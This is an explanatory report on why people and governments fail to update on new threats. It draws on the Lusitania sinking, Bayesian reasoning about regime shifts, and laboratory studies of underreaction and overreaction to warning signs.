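# Complacency about new technological threats: why people and governments fail to update when circumstances change

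## What counts as complacency about a new threat

Complacency about a new threat means keeping a belief or policy after the evidence has stopped supporting it, when the danger has no close precedent. Travellers and householders can be complacent, as can cabinets and armies. This report also covers the opposite mistake, an expensive response to a danger that never existed, because a rule that makes people act faster on good warnings usually makes them act faster on bad ones too.

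On the morning of 1 May 1915, the British liner *Lusitania* was about to leave New York for Liverpool. In that day's newspapers, the German embassy warned that British ships in the war zone around the British Isles were liable to destruction and that travellers sailed in them at their own risk. The embassy had placed the notice in fifty American papers, in some of them next to Cunard's advertisement for the ship, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Lusitania, Sinking of* (2019). According to a press report of the time, reproduced in Gare Maritime's *The Lusitania*, the notice "had no effect on the traveling public". The steamship offices described the last-minute cancellations as "no more than customary". Six days later a German submarine torpedoed the ship off Ireland, and 1,198 of the 1,959 people aboard died.

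Complacency is keeping a belief or policy that the available evidence no longer supports, judged by what people could know at the time. Whether the passengers were complacent therefore depends on how sensibly they weighed the evidence before boarding, not on whether they survived. A passenger who dismissed a strong warning would have been complacent even if he had arrived safely.

A threat is new when it comes from conditions that did not exist while the past record was building up, so the record is little help in judging it. Such a change in the process that produces events is called a regime shift. Americans had known since mid-February 1915 that Germany meant to attack ships in the war zone. Safe crossings before then gave a passenger almost no evidence about the new danger, and the few since then gave only a little. If each voyage had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, five voyages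 in a row would still have ended safely about 59% of the time.

Cunard's chairman, Booth, testified at the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry in June 1915 that no ship torpedoed by a submarine until then had been going faster than 14 knots, according to the newspaper report *At Sea*. The *Lusitania* could make 21 knots, even with six boilers shut down to save coal. But Booth also told the inquiry that this was considerably faster than any other Atlantic steamer in service. Submarines had therefore had very few chances to attack a liner that fast, so their failure to sink one was much weaker evidence of safety than he supposed.

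### Three failures

Someone who doesn't act on a warning may have missed it, may have read it and disbelieved it, or may have believed it and still done nothing. These cases look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies, and much bad advice about preparedness comes from confusing them.

Many of the *Lusitania*'s passengers missed the warning. It appeared only in the sailing-day papers, and Gare Maritime's historians think most passengers did not hear of it until they were on the ship. An earlier and more widely published warning would have helped them. Even one more day would have given them time to think and rebook.

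Other Lusitania passengers saw the warning but did not believe it. The *Report* of the Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry concluded that the people threatened did not take the threats seriously, and apparently thought it impossible that the German government could contemplate such an atrocity. Cunard's staff encouraged this disbelief. rmslusitania.info's *Final Crossing* recounts that Charles Sumner, the company's New York representative, and William Turner, the captain, both dismissed the warning, and Sumner could point to the ship's speed. Printing the notice in more newspapers would not have helped passengers who had read it and thought it was a bluff. They needed a reason to trust it, such as a statement from the US government that the threat was serious.

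Before Pearl Harbor, American officials also noticed a threat without really believing in it. Senior officers knew that Japan had often started wars with surprise attacks, and the air defence plan for Hawaii warned of a dawn assault. Officials still almost ruled out an attack, because it seemed suicidal for Japan to start a war with a much stronger power. Johnson and Madin, in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, take this account from the intelligence historian David Kahn.

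Some people believe a warning and still do nothing. Annie Williams was travelling with six children on her neighbours' generosity. She had no money, and no home or job to return to if she left the ship. Nobody knows what she thought of the notice, but someone in her position could have believed it and still sailed. More evidence would not have helped her, but a refund and seven berths on a neutral ship might have saved the family.

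Governments can also recognise a threat and fail to act. Johnson and Madin argue that officials had long understood the flaws in American counterterrorism before 11 September 2001, but that the money and the will to correct them were missing. Of the five causes they give for late adaptation, two concern perception and belief: hypothetical dangers do not trigger the senses, and psychological biases favour the status quo. The other three (entrenched leaders, bureaucratic resistance and electoral politics) can prevent action even when a government's experts are convinced. Failing to act on a recognised threat is not always a fault, because the burden of a precaution sometimes outweighs the risk.

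### Four outcomes

A threat is either real or not, and people either act or carry on.

| | People act | People carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat is real** | Preparation, which may prevent the harm or reduce it | Missed warning |
| **The threat is not real** | False alarm | Justified calm |

If we judge policies only by the real warnings they missed, every cautious policy looks wise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency receives 100 warnings a year and five of them are real. If it acts on the ten that look strongest, it might catch three attacks, miss two and respond needlessly seven times. If it acts on forty, it might catch all five and respond needlessly thirty-five times. Acting on forty prevents two more attacks but adds 28 needless responses, so it is better only if one missed attack does more harm than fourteen needless responses. That may well be true when the threat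 is a nuclear attack, but probably not when it is a suspicious parcel.

The table is harder to fill in than it looks because when preparation works, nothing happens, and the warning then resembles a false alarm. Johnson and Madin concede that a highly adaptable state might prevent 99 disasters out of 100 and that such successes rarely make the news. A real danger can also fail to strike through luck. Submarines were rumoured to have followed the *Lusitania* on earlier wartime crossings, but the ship arrived safely each time, perhaps because the rumours were false or perhaps because it was lucky.

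Officials can also err by believing too much. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on surveys of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but the gap was 33 percentage points for statements they thought likely and 22 for those they thought unlikely, so they leaned towards believing things that were false. Friedman connects this tendency with threat inflation and with overestimating the chance that the status quo will change, which is roughly the opposite of complacency.

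The finding is limited because the officials were answering quick survey questions, many of them about current facts such as NATO's share of world defence spending, and because a false belief that all is well would count as a false positive, just as a false belief in a threat would. Friedman also discusses an earlier study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Still, the survey is some evidence against the view that security officials need only be more willing to believe alarming claims.

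### Hindsight and the famous failures

After the Lusitania sank, a popular song blamed the dead: "Although they were warned / the warning was scorned". Barbara McDermott, who had been aboard as a child, was still asking in old age what her mother should have done.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past event more foreseeable than it was, because one knows the outcome. People looking back at the *Lusitania* notice the sign that mattered, which was the notice, and overlook most of what else the passengers had heard by 1 May. Newspapers had been saying for weeks that the Germans were out to get the liner, and none of this had yet come true. Some passengers had telegrams from unknown senders saying that submarines would torpedo the ship. At least 77 had sailed on the ship since September 1914 and could tell the others that a big, fast ship got through.

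Even a fair observer cannot grade a judgement on one outcome. Friedman describes a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 percent and loses. The general may have judged badly, or he may have estimated the odds correctly and been unlucky. Only a large number of such judgements can show which. Similarly, about one in ten warnings with a 10 percent chance of coming true will do so, and the people who disregarded those warnings will look foolish.

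McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) suggest that officials may base anti-terror decisions partly on the blame they expect for failing to prevent an attack, when they ought to base them on how likely attacks are. An official who expects to lose his job over a missed attack, but expects no criticism for wasting money, has good reason to overreact.

Lists of famous failures are similarly flawed because they leave out the ignored warnings that came to nothing. Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and 11 September are memorable because the ignored warnings came true. A list of ten such cases therefore doesn't show how often people are wrong to ignore a warning. They may have ignored only ten warnings and been wrong every time, or ignored ten thousand and nearly always been right.

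Johnson and Madin try to avoid this problem by using an existing list of seven turning points in American security policy since the Second World War, which originated at the US Air War College. They check whether a disaster preceded each turning point and whether the country had failed to expect it and prepare for it. All seven cases fit, with three partial exceptions. Using an existing list is better than choosing the cases themselves, but this one includes only dramatic changes in policy. It would omit a threat that Washington met early with a modest shift in budget. The coding is also generous, since it counts the collapse of the Soviet Union as partly a disaster because of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The results give some support to the claim that big changes follow shocks, but they cannot show how often governments fail to adapt. Johnson and Madin themselves call for a fuller test.

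Judging complacency fairly requires establishing who knew what at the time, and what that knowledge should have led them to believe and do. Most passengers on the *Lusitania* were generally aware of danger and had perhaps an hour to consider a specific notice, so there is little basis for calling them complacent. Cunard, by contrast, had had since February to consider the danger. *The Voyage*, on rmslusitania.info, reports that the inquiry found the decision to run on fewer boilers proper in the circumstances. Running at full power would have meant operating at a loss.

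The failure to take easy precautions is harder to excuse. Michael Byrne, a first-class passenger who survived the sinking of the Lusitania, complained that the portholes were open, that nobody had shown passengers how to put on a life jacket, and that the ship was making only about fifteen knots off the Irish coast. He wrote a month later and in anger, so hindsight may have coloured his letter. The crew had also swung out the lifeboats that morning. But a life-jacket drill takes so little time and effort that it would have been worth holding even if the chance of an attack had been one in a hundred.

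### Normalcy bias and the originality bias

What happened on the pier is usually called normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of disaster as part of ordinary life. Clearer Thinking's *Normalcy Bias* (2020) gives the standard example of coastal city residents who refuse to leave before a hurricane because they have weathered storms before. The term is adequate as a description of this behavior, but using it as an explanation is circular, because the only evidence for the bias is that the residents stayed.

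Calling the *Lusitania*'s passengers complacent does not explain why they sailed despite the warning notice, or predict which of them were more likely to cancel. Experienced passengers may have generalised from earlier crossings. Nervous ones may have been reassured by the calm of the others, or by the crew's talk of naval escorts. Some may have been too embarrassed to walk off. If past experience kept people aboard, first-time travellers should have been more willing to leave. If the calm of others did, people who read the notice alone at home should have cancelled more often than people who heard of it in a crowd.

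There is also some doubt about the strength of the pattern. *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (Yamori, 2009) argues that the bias is weak when people face an alert and takes shape later, as they try to make sense of what happened. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that people never underrate warnings, but it fits the surviving evidence from New York fairly well. First-class men told reporters that the notice was "Tommyrot" and the best joke they had heard all day. Gare Maritime's historians advise discounting these remarks, because a prominent man in 1915 would not have admitted to a journalist that he was scared. The steamship offices that reported ordinary cancellations also had a motive to play down any alarm, since they were selling tickets.

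The originality bias, a narrower idea with experiments behind it, is the tendency to undervalue very new ideas. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, asked 181 undergraduates to play a manager at an advertising agency and rate the originality of six teams' campaigns, which experts had already rated. The students made smaller errors about the most original campaigns when they actively analysed what was original in them. The researchers proposed three reasons for such errors: people judge an idea against their current goals, anchor on past performance, and lack ready information about whatever is new. The second and third reasons would apply just as easily to a new weapon.

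Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, found that resistance to creative ideas depends on circumstances. They used a timed word-sorting test, in which pairing words like "novel" more quickly with words like "poison" counts as a negative association. They made some of the 73 participants uncertain by telling them that a random lottery might bring them extra pay. These participants leaned against creativity and towards practicality, while the rest leaned the other way. When asked directly, both groups were about equally favourable towards creativity. In a second experiment, half of 140 students wrote an essay defending the claim that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half defended the opposite. The first half then rated an inventive running shoe as less creative, at 5.06 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale. The samples are small and the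 effect on the ratings is modest. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for responding to new threats, because they bring uncertainty.

Disagreement may add to the resistance. Wayne Johnson and colleagues found that people's opinions of an idea vary more the newer it is. "People interpret disagreement as risk," Johnson explains in *The fate of novel ideas* (2024), and so they rate the idea lower. People might likewise discount warnings about an unfamiliar danger when experts disagree about it, although Johnson studied creative ideas, not warnings.

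In a 2022 essay for The Conversation, Sam Hunter and Gina Scott Ligon, psychologists who study terrorism, argue that a novel weapon is hard to judge from experience and takes more effort to think about, and that nobody is looking out for it. It can also threaten established interests. For example, a firm that sells bulletproof glass will not want to advertise a weapon that passes through it. An analyst who takes the weapon seriously risks looking silly. They add that novelty is not the same as danger and that people rightly dismiss many new ideas.

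All of this is plausible, but none of the participants in these experiments was judging a danger. Undergraduates who underrate a new running shoe may still be quick to fear an unfamiliar weapon. Direct evidence is still scarce. NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* describes a current project at Hunter's research centre. The researchers plan controlled experiments on how people use AI systems to come up with harmful ideas, but for "novel threat bias" they plan a case report on failures to assess emerging attack methods. That report will have the same problem as any other list of failures.

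### What different kinds of evidence can show

We can say that people changed their minds too little only if we have a standard for how much they should have changed them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides that standard. Researchers can apply it exactly in laboratory experiments because they set the odds and know the right answer, but the stakes are a few dollars and nobody is frightened. Studies of people in real or staged emergencies include some of the fear and the presence of others, but there is no exact answer to compare their responses with. Budgets and election results show what governments and voters did, which may differ from what they believed. Public inquiries can establish who received which warning, but the investigators already know the outcome when they start.

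Historical archives, which are unusually rich for the Munich agreement of 1938, let a reader follow beliefs from week to week, but in cases that are famous for having gone wrong. Dated forecasts of AI progress avoid hindsight because the forecasters made them before the outcome was known. Some of these forecasters warn of larger dangers, but nobody knows yet whether those dangers are real, so it isn't yet clear which box of the table the warnings belong in.

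## How much a sign of change should alter a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its diagnosticity, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a householder thinks there is a 20% chance that the river will flood tonight, and then hears a siren that is three times as likely to sound on flood nights as on other nights, her odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. If the siren were equally likely to sound on both kinds of night, its diagnosticity would be one, however loud it was, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

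This works when the facts stay put and only the evidence changes. With a regime shift, the facts can change between one sign and the next, so that someone who was right to feel safe in January is wrong in March. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give the arithmetic for a simple case, which they needed in order to score volunteers' guesses in a laboratory. Conditions start out normal, may shift in any period, and never shift back. Let p be the probability that the shift has already happened, and q the transition probability. Before looking at the next sign, raise p to allow for a shift since the last one:

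p + (1 − p)q

The next step is to convert the result into odds, then multiply those odds by the diagnosticity, d, if the sign is a warning, or divide them by d if it is reassuring.

Suppose three warnings arrive in consecutive periods, and everyone starts out sure that nothing has changed, so p is 0. Conditions have a 5% chance of shifting in each period. The warning sign appears in 90% of periods after a shift and 10% of periods before it, so d is 9. Before the first warning, the chance of a shift raises p from 0 to 5%, which is odds of 1:19. The warning multiplies those odds by 9, to 9:19, so p becomes 32%. Before the second warning, the chance of a shift in that period raises p to about 36%, and the warning then raises it to 83%. After the third warning, p is 98%.

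In another world, conditions have only a 2% chance of shifting in each period, and the sign is weak. It appears in 60% of periods after a shift but also in 40% of periods before it, so d is 1.5.

| Probability that conditions have shifted | q = 0.05, d = 9 | q = 0.02, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After one warning | 32% | 3% |
| After two | 83% | 7% |
| After three | 98% | 13% |

Conditions had three chances to shift, which puts the probability at 6% before counting the warnings, nearly half of the 13%. Most of the gap between the two worlds comes from the reliability of the sign. Three warnings from the reliable sign would bring the probability to 95% even with a 2% chance of a shift, while three from the weak sign would bring it to only 29% even with a 5% chance.

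Two people can therefore see the same three warnings and reasonably end up at 98% and 13%. A critic who calls the calmer one complacent has to show that she should have known the sign was reliable.

### When to act and when to wait

A 13% chance of danger can justify a precaution if the precaution costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. The usual rule is to act when the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of acting. If the loss would be 100 and a precaution costs 10, the expected loss at 13% is 13, so the precaution is worth taking, even though it will prove unnecessary 87 times in 100. This assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, it saves 6.5 on average, which is less than it costs.

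So someone can be right to change her mind only a little and still be wrong to do nothing. When the possible loss is enormous, the signs hardly affect whether a precaution is worth taking. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, and in both worlds the probability was already higher than that before the first warning arrived. But this argument can justify a precaution against almost any disaster somebody can imagine, since few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

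Often the choice is between acting now and waiting for another sign. Waiting is useful only if the next sign could change the decision. In the world with the weak sign, the probability is 13% and the precaution is worth taking above 10%. A reassuring second sign would lower the probability only to 10.3%, so the precaution would still be worth taking. Waiting for more evidence of the same weak kind may never settle the matter. In the world with the reliable sign, the probability after one warning is 32%, and a reassuring second sign would lower it to 6%, so a short wait could avoid an unnecessary precaution.

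Waiting is also more dangerous when preparation is slow. A town that can fill its sandbags in a day only needs to consider how likely the danger is now. If a sea wall takes ten years to build, delaying the start by a year leaves the town unprotected in the eleventh year from now. With a 2% chance of a shift each year, a 13% probability that the shift has already happened grows to 29% over ten years if nobody learns anything more. A year's delay to the wall therefore exposes the town to more than twice the danger that a year's delay to the sandbags does. But a sea wall is expensive and the town can't get its money back, so it makes sense to want better evidence before paying for one. Surveying the coast and buying the land would shorten the wait without committing the town to building the wall.

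### What a safe record can establish

Massey and Wu note that q and d are often unknown, and perhaps unknowable, outside the laboratory. They give two examples from business but warn against reading too much into them. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental change in the technology and committed significant resources to the method, but the change never came. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, was slow to make one and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. Neither company could have looked up how often its industry changes or how reliably a rival's enthusiasm signals a change.

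People usually have instead a record in which nothing has gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give fellow surgeons a rule for interpreting such a record. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit on its probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. If the risk in each case is r, the chance of n safe cases in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r at which that chance is 5%, because any larger risk would make such a record even less likely.

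The shortcut works for records of more than about 30 cases. For shorter ones, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula set out in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. Five safe years rule out only risks above 45% a year, and thirty rule out risks above about 10%. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, but that record is still compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year.

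How hard anyone looked for harm also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim that no harm occurred to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk, either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the limit in decisions, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire, and that it is better to use all the available information. A town that has gone thirty years without a flood or a meteor strike has the same upper limit of 10% for both. If it based its decisions on that limit, it would prepare for meteors as much as for floods.

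The formula is even less reliable for a new threat, because it assumes that the risk was the same in every year of the record. If conditions changed last spring, only the time since then counts, just as the *Lusitania*'s crossings before February 1915 were almost no evidence that later ones would be safe. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* handles this problem sensibly by using the long survival of our species to set an upper limit only on the risk from natural causes, which our predecessors also faced. It leaves out the newer risks from nuclear weapons and climate change.

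Calm since the last known change is reassuring only if any new danger would probably have become apparent by now, because conditions may have shifted again without anyone noticing. In the world with the weak sign, even during an endless run of reassuring signs, the probability of a shift never falls below about 1.3%. It gradually rises to about 4% and stays there, because each new period brings another chance of a shift and the weak sign can only partly rule it out. With the reliable sign, the probability settles below 1%, even though shifts are more frequent in that world.

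People who estimate the probability of an event from past cases must decide which cases to count. The set they choose is called a reference class. A passenger on the *Lusitania* could have counted the ship's own safe crossings. Cunard's chairman compared the ship with the slower ones that submarines had already torpedoed. A more pessimistic choice would have been all British ships in the war zone since February, some of which submarines had sunk. Limiting the class to the cases most like the new one may leave only a handful, while broadening it adds many cases that mostly differ from the new one in some way that may matter.

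There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, so it is sensible to try several and see whether the decision changes. If a precaution is worth taking under all of them, the choice of class doesn't matter. If it is worth taking under only one, the dispute is about which class to use, as it often is in arguments about AI, and collecting more cases from a favourite class will not settle it.

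### A rule that is nearly always right

Most alarming predictions turn out to be wrong, so someone who dismisses all of them will usually be right. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Scott Alexander (2022) imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who sometimes hears a noise. It has always been the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer would learn just as much from a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

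The guard would say "it's the wind" whether or not there were robbers outside, so his opinion has a diagnosticity of one and his employer learns nothing from it. It is reasonable for him to believe that any single noise is the wind, but he is wrong to ignore it. If one noise in a thousand is a robber and a robbery would cost $50,000, ignoring a noise costs $50 on average, while walking to the door takes him a minute.

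Alexander also imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her vulcanologists are honest and occasionally report that the lava looks odd. The others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who were confident and right. After five hundred years, the rock's followers hold every post, the volcano erupts, and everyone dies. At those odds, the rock's followers have about a 61% chance of being right for all five hundred years, so no queen could tell from their record alone that their advice was worthless.

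Consulting more experts can make someone overconfident. Alexander describes a person who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, asks several experts who all claim to have extra evidence, and becomes 99.999% sure. His estimate of the chance of disaster has fallen a hundredfold, but if the experts were all relying on the same rule of thumb, he should have stayed at 99.9%.

The story is a parable, so it can't show how many real experts behave this way. It's also unclear whether the honest vulcanologists were much use. They admit that the lava is always weird in some way, so their warnings may have had a diagnosticity barely above one. The queen would have done better to ask each adviser what he would expect to see before an eruption, and to check the answers against other volcanoes. Alexander thinks that people who are easily tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas should cherish the rock.

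### Doubting the model or doubting the source

Bayes' rule cannot raise the estimate of someone who has ruled out a danger completely. If p and q are both zero, the odds are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by nine. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann point out that Bayesian theory does not explain how people react to events they had not foreseen.

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, offers a theory that covers both such events and those that people thought possible but very unlikely. A person in his theory has several models of the world, ranks them by plausibility, and uses only the top one. When news arrives, she checks how probable that model made it. If the probability was above some threshold, she keeps the model and updates by Bayes' rule. If it was at or below the threshold, she rejects the model, ranks all her models again in light of the news, and adopts whichever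 is now on top.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister thinks it 90% likely that a neighbouring country is peaceful and 10% likely that it is preparing for war. A peaceful neighbour would have a 1% chance of mobilising its army this year, and a hostile one a 50% chance. The minister acts on the likelier model and rejects it only if something happens that it gave less than a 5% chance. Until the army mobilises, he is complacent, behaving as if peace were certain, while a Bayesian would allow for the 10% chance of hostility. When the army mobilises, he rejects the peaceful model and overreacts, treating the neighbour as certainly hostile when the probability is 85%.

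Now suppose that a peaceful neighbour had a 6% chance of mobilising. That is just above the minister's threshold, so he goes on assuming peace, although a Bayesian would put the chance of hostile intent at 48%. A small difference in how surprising an event is can determine whether the minister keeps his belief unchanged or reverses it completely.

Using one model at a time can be reasonable. In a 2010 working paper, Ortoleva describes an investor whose economic model gave a financial crisis a tiny probability. After a crisis, she wonders whether she had the wrong model all along. Ortoleva suggests that people may put off considering every possible model until something goes wrong, because doing so takes time and effort. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that if someone changes models only rarely, a bookmaker can offer bets that guarantee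 her a loss, but only a small one. His result doesn't cover the harm from having ignored the other models until then, which for the minister could be a lost war.

A surprised person can also keep her model of the world and doubt the source of the news. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, compare two text messages asking for money. The recipient worries about what has happened to the sender if the message comes from a family member, but suspects a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, because an acquaintance is so unlikely to ask.

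In their theory, the listener gives some probability to the official account of how a source works and the rest to an alternative. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a warning system works as advertised and a 20% chance that it is broken and gives a warning half the time, whatever is happening. If the advertised warning rates are 90% after a shift and 10% before, her doubts reduce the system's diagnosticity from 9 to about 4.6. If the advertised rates are 9% and 1%, the official diagnosticity is still 9, but her doubts reduce it to about 1.6. The rarer the warning is supposed to be, the more likely it is that a broken system produced it. Many signs of a new threat have never been seen before, so they are easy to dismiss as noise.

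The same reasoning applies to the three warnings in this section's first calculation. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to be in either world might expect to end up halfway between 98% and 13%, at about 55%. The correct answer is 45%, because the warnings are evidence that the sign is weak as well as evidence of danger. Three warnings in a row occur about 7% of the time where the sign is weak, since false alarms are so common there, and 4% of the time where it is reliable.

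Noor and Yang show that this kind of underreaction to surprises arises whenever the listener thinks a source is either informative or pure noise. They also show that distrust can protect an existing opinion. Someone already confident of safety finds a warning more surprising than a worried person does, so it can lower her trust in the source more and lead her to discount the warning, even though she follows Bayes' rule. Whether she is complacent depends on whether her distrust was justified.

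A second, independent source would help distinguish the two reactions. A person who dismissed the first report as noise should take it much more seriously once that source confirms it. For Ortoleva's minister, one sufficiently shocking report is enough. Both theories describe ways people might reason, but neither predicts which way a particular minister will reason.

Bayes' rule is also a less reliable standard when people start with the wrong model. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian ways of updating can then do better than the rule. The values of q and d are guesses when a threat is new, so a departure from the rule does not prove that someone reasoned badly.

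### Whether it is safer to underreact

*The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) argues that if people can't change their beliefs by exactly the right amount, it is better to change them too little than too much. In the paper's model, an opponent knows how a person responds to evidence but doesn't see what evidence she has received. He offers her a choice of bets, and she may decline them all. If she overreacts, he can make her expected loss as large as he likes, but if she underreacts, he can't make her lose on average.

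Suppose there is a 50% chance that conditions have shifted, and a sign should move that estimate to either 70% or 30%. Someone who overreacts moves to 90% or 10%. When she is at 90%, an opponent offers her a bet that wins $100 if conditions have shifted and loses $400 if they haven't. She accepts because she expects to gain $50 on average, but at the correct 70% she loses $50 on average. The opponent can multiply that loss by a thousand by raising the stakes by the same factor.

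Someone who underreacts moves only to 60% or 40%, and she too will make bad bets. At 40%, she would accept a bet that wins $65 or loses $35, although at the correct 30% it loses her $5 on average. But she would also accept any such bet at 60%, when the correct figure is 70%, and this one would then earn her $35 on average. Her gains after one sign more than cover her losses after the other.

The result is sound, but it depends on assumptions that often fail when the danger is real. Someone who declines every bet loses nothing, so the theorem guarantees only that an underreacter will do no worse than someone who never acts. By von Beringe and Whitmeyer's definition, the queen of a volcanic island who ignores every sign is an underreacter. Nobody can exploit her, but the volcano still kills her. The theorem leaves out the losses she could have prevented by acting.

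The opponent also chooses the stakes after working out how his victim thinks, as a swindler does and as a government may do when it bluffs to make its rival waste money on defence. Volcanoes and viruses do not strike at a time chosen to exploit anyone's errors, and for dangers like these the relative harm of the two mistakes depends on what a precaution costs and how much it would save.

Finally, the person must start from the right probability. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two possible states and two possible signs, someone who starts from the wrong probability always overreacts to one of the signs. If she starts out thinking a shift is much less likely than it is, a reassuring sign will leave her more confident than it should. This is an overreaction to good news, and the opponent can offer her a bet on continued safety that she will be far too willing to take.

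## Laboratory experiments on noticing that conditions have changed

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards tested people with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. A typical person puts the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Edwards concluded that people change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. He estimated that it takes between two and five observations to move an opinion as far as one observation should.

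Psychologists call this tendency to revise beliefs too little conservatism, and for a while it seemed to apply generally. Then Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1973 that people make the opposite mistake, drawing conclusions too readily from very small samples.

Dale Griffin and Tversky reconciled the two findings in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how far one can trust the writer. People attend mostly to strength. Suppose a coin is biased either 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. Four heads in five tosses look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but they justify only 93% confidence in a bias towards heads, compared with 97%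 for the longer series. The justified confidence depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which is three in the first case and four in the second. Most studies that found conservatism had used large samples, while most that found the opposite had used small ones.

### The red bin and the blue bin

Massey and Wu studied what happens when conditions can change during an experiment, unlike in the experiments with bags and coins. They recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago who were comfortable with probability and had typically taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. In each of 18 rounds, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time, starting with a bin of mostly red balls. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each ball, the subjects estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

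The subjects had all the information they needed to work out the correct answer. The screen showed the transition probability (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the mix of colours in each bin, which gave a blue ball a diagnosticity of 1.5, 3 or 9. Combining the four probabilities with the three diagnosticities made twelve conditions. Subjects could win or lose up to ten cents on each estimate, depending on how close it came to the truth, and at the end of each round they learned whether and when the switch had occurred. They earned $11.62 on average, compared with the $14.23 they would have earned by following Bayes' rule exactly.

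Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produced them, a tendency they call system neglect. Here is the probability of a change that someone should estimate after two blue balls in a row in four of the twelve conditions, and her error in each if she always said 60%.

| Condition | Correct probability of a switch | Error of someone who always says 60% |
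|---|---|---|
| Weak sign (1.5), change rare (5%) | 17% | 43 points too high |
| Weak sign (1.5), change common (20%) | 52% | 8 points too high |
| Reliable sign (9), change rare (5%) | 83% | 23 points too low |
| Reliable sign (9), change common (20%) | 96% | 36 points too low |

The same habit makes her jumpy in the first condition and complacent in the last. But system neglect doesn't predict how cautious she is in general. A timid person who always said 15% would underreact in all four conditions, and a bold one who always said 97% would overreact in all of them. Relative to the correct answer, both would still react most in the first condition and least in the last. System neglect therefore predicts where people will underreact more than they do elsewhere, and an experiment can still support it even if everyone underreacts in every condition.

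After a blue ball, the median subject raised the estimate by 8.4 percentage points, when under Bayes' rule it should have risen by 15.8. Massey and Wu calculated the correct revision from the subject's own previous estimate, so that earlier mistakes did not count twice. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. They underreacted most where the sign was most reliable and change most common, moving by 11.6 points instead of 23.1. After a red ball, which was a reassuring sign, they should have lowered their estimates by 2.8 points, but the median change was almost zero.

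In the opposite condition, where the sign was weakest and change rarest, subjects revised their estimates by 2.2 points when the correct revision was 5.6. This shortfall was much smaller in points than the one in the first condition, as the hypothesis predicts, but larger as a share of the correct revision. Subjects made about two-fifths of the correct revision here and half of it in the first condition, so these two conditions are weak evidence by themselves. A model that Massey and Wu fitted to the estimates from all twelve conditions is more persuasive. It implies that subjects treated the weakest sign as if its diagnosticity were about 2.1, when it was 1.5, and the strongest as if it were about 5.5, when it was 9.

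Careless answers might produce a similar pattern, because nearly every slip is an underestimate when the correct answer is close to 100%. So in a second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones justify an estimate of 41% when the sign is weak and change is rare. The less striking sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red justifies the same estimate when the sign is fairly reliable and change is more common. Carelessness should have led to the same errors in both cases, but subjects tended to estimate too high in the first kind of condition and too low in the second. Of the 32 subjects, 29 mostly fitted this pattern.

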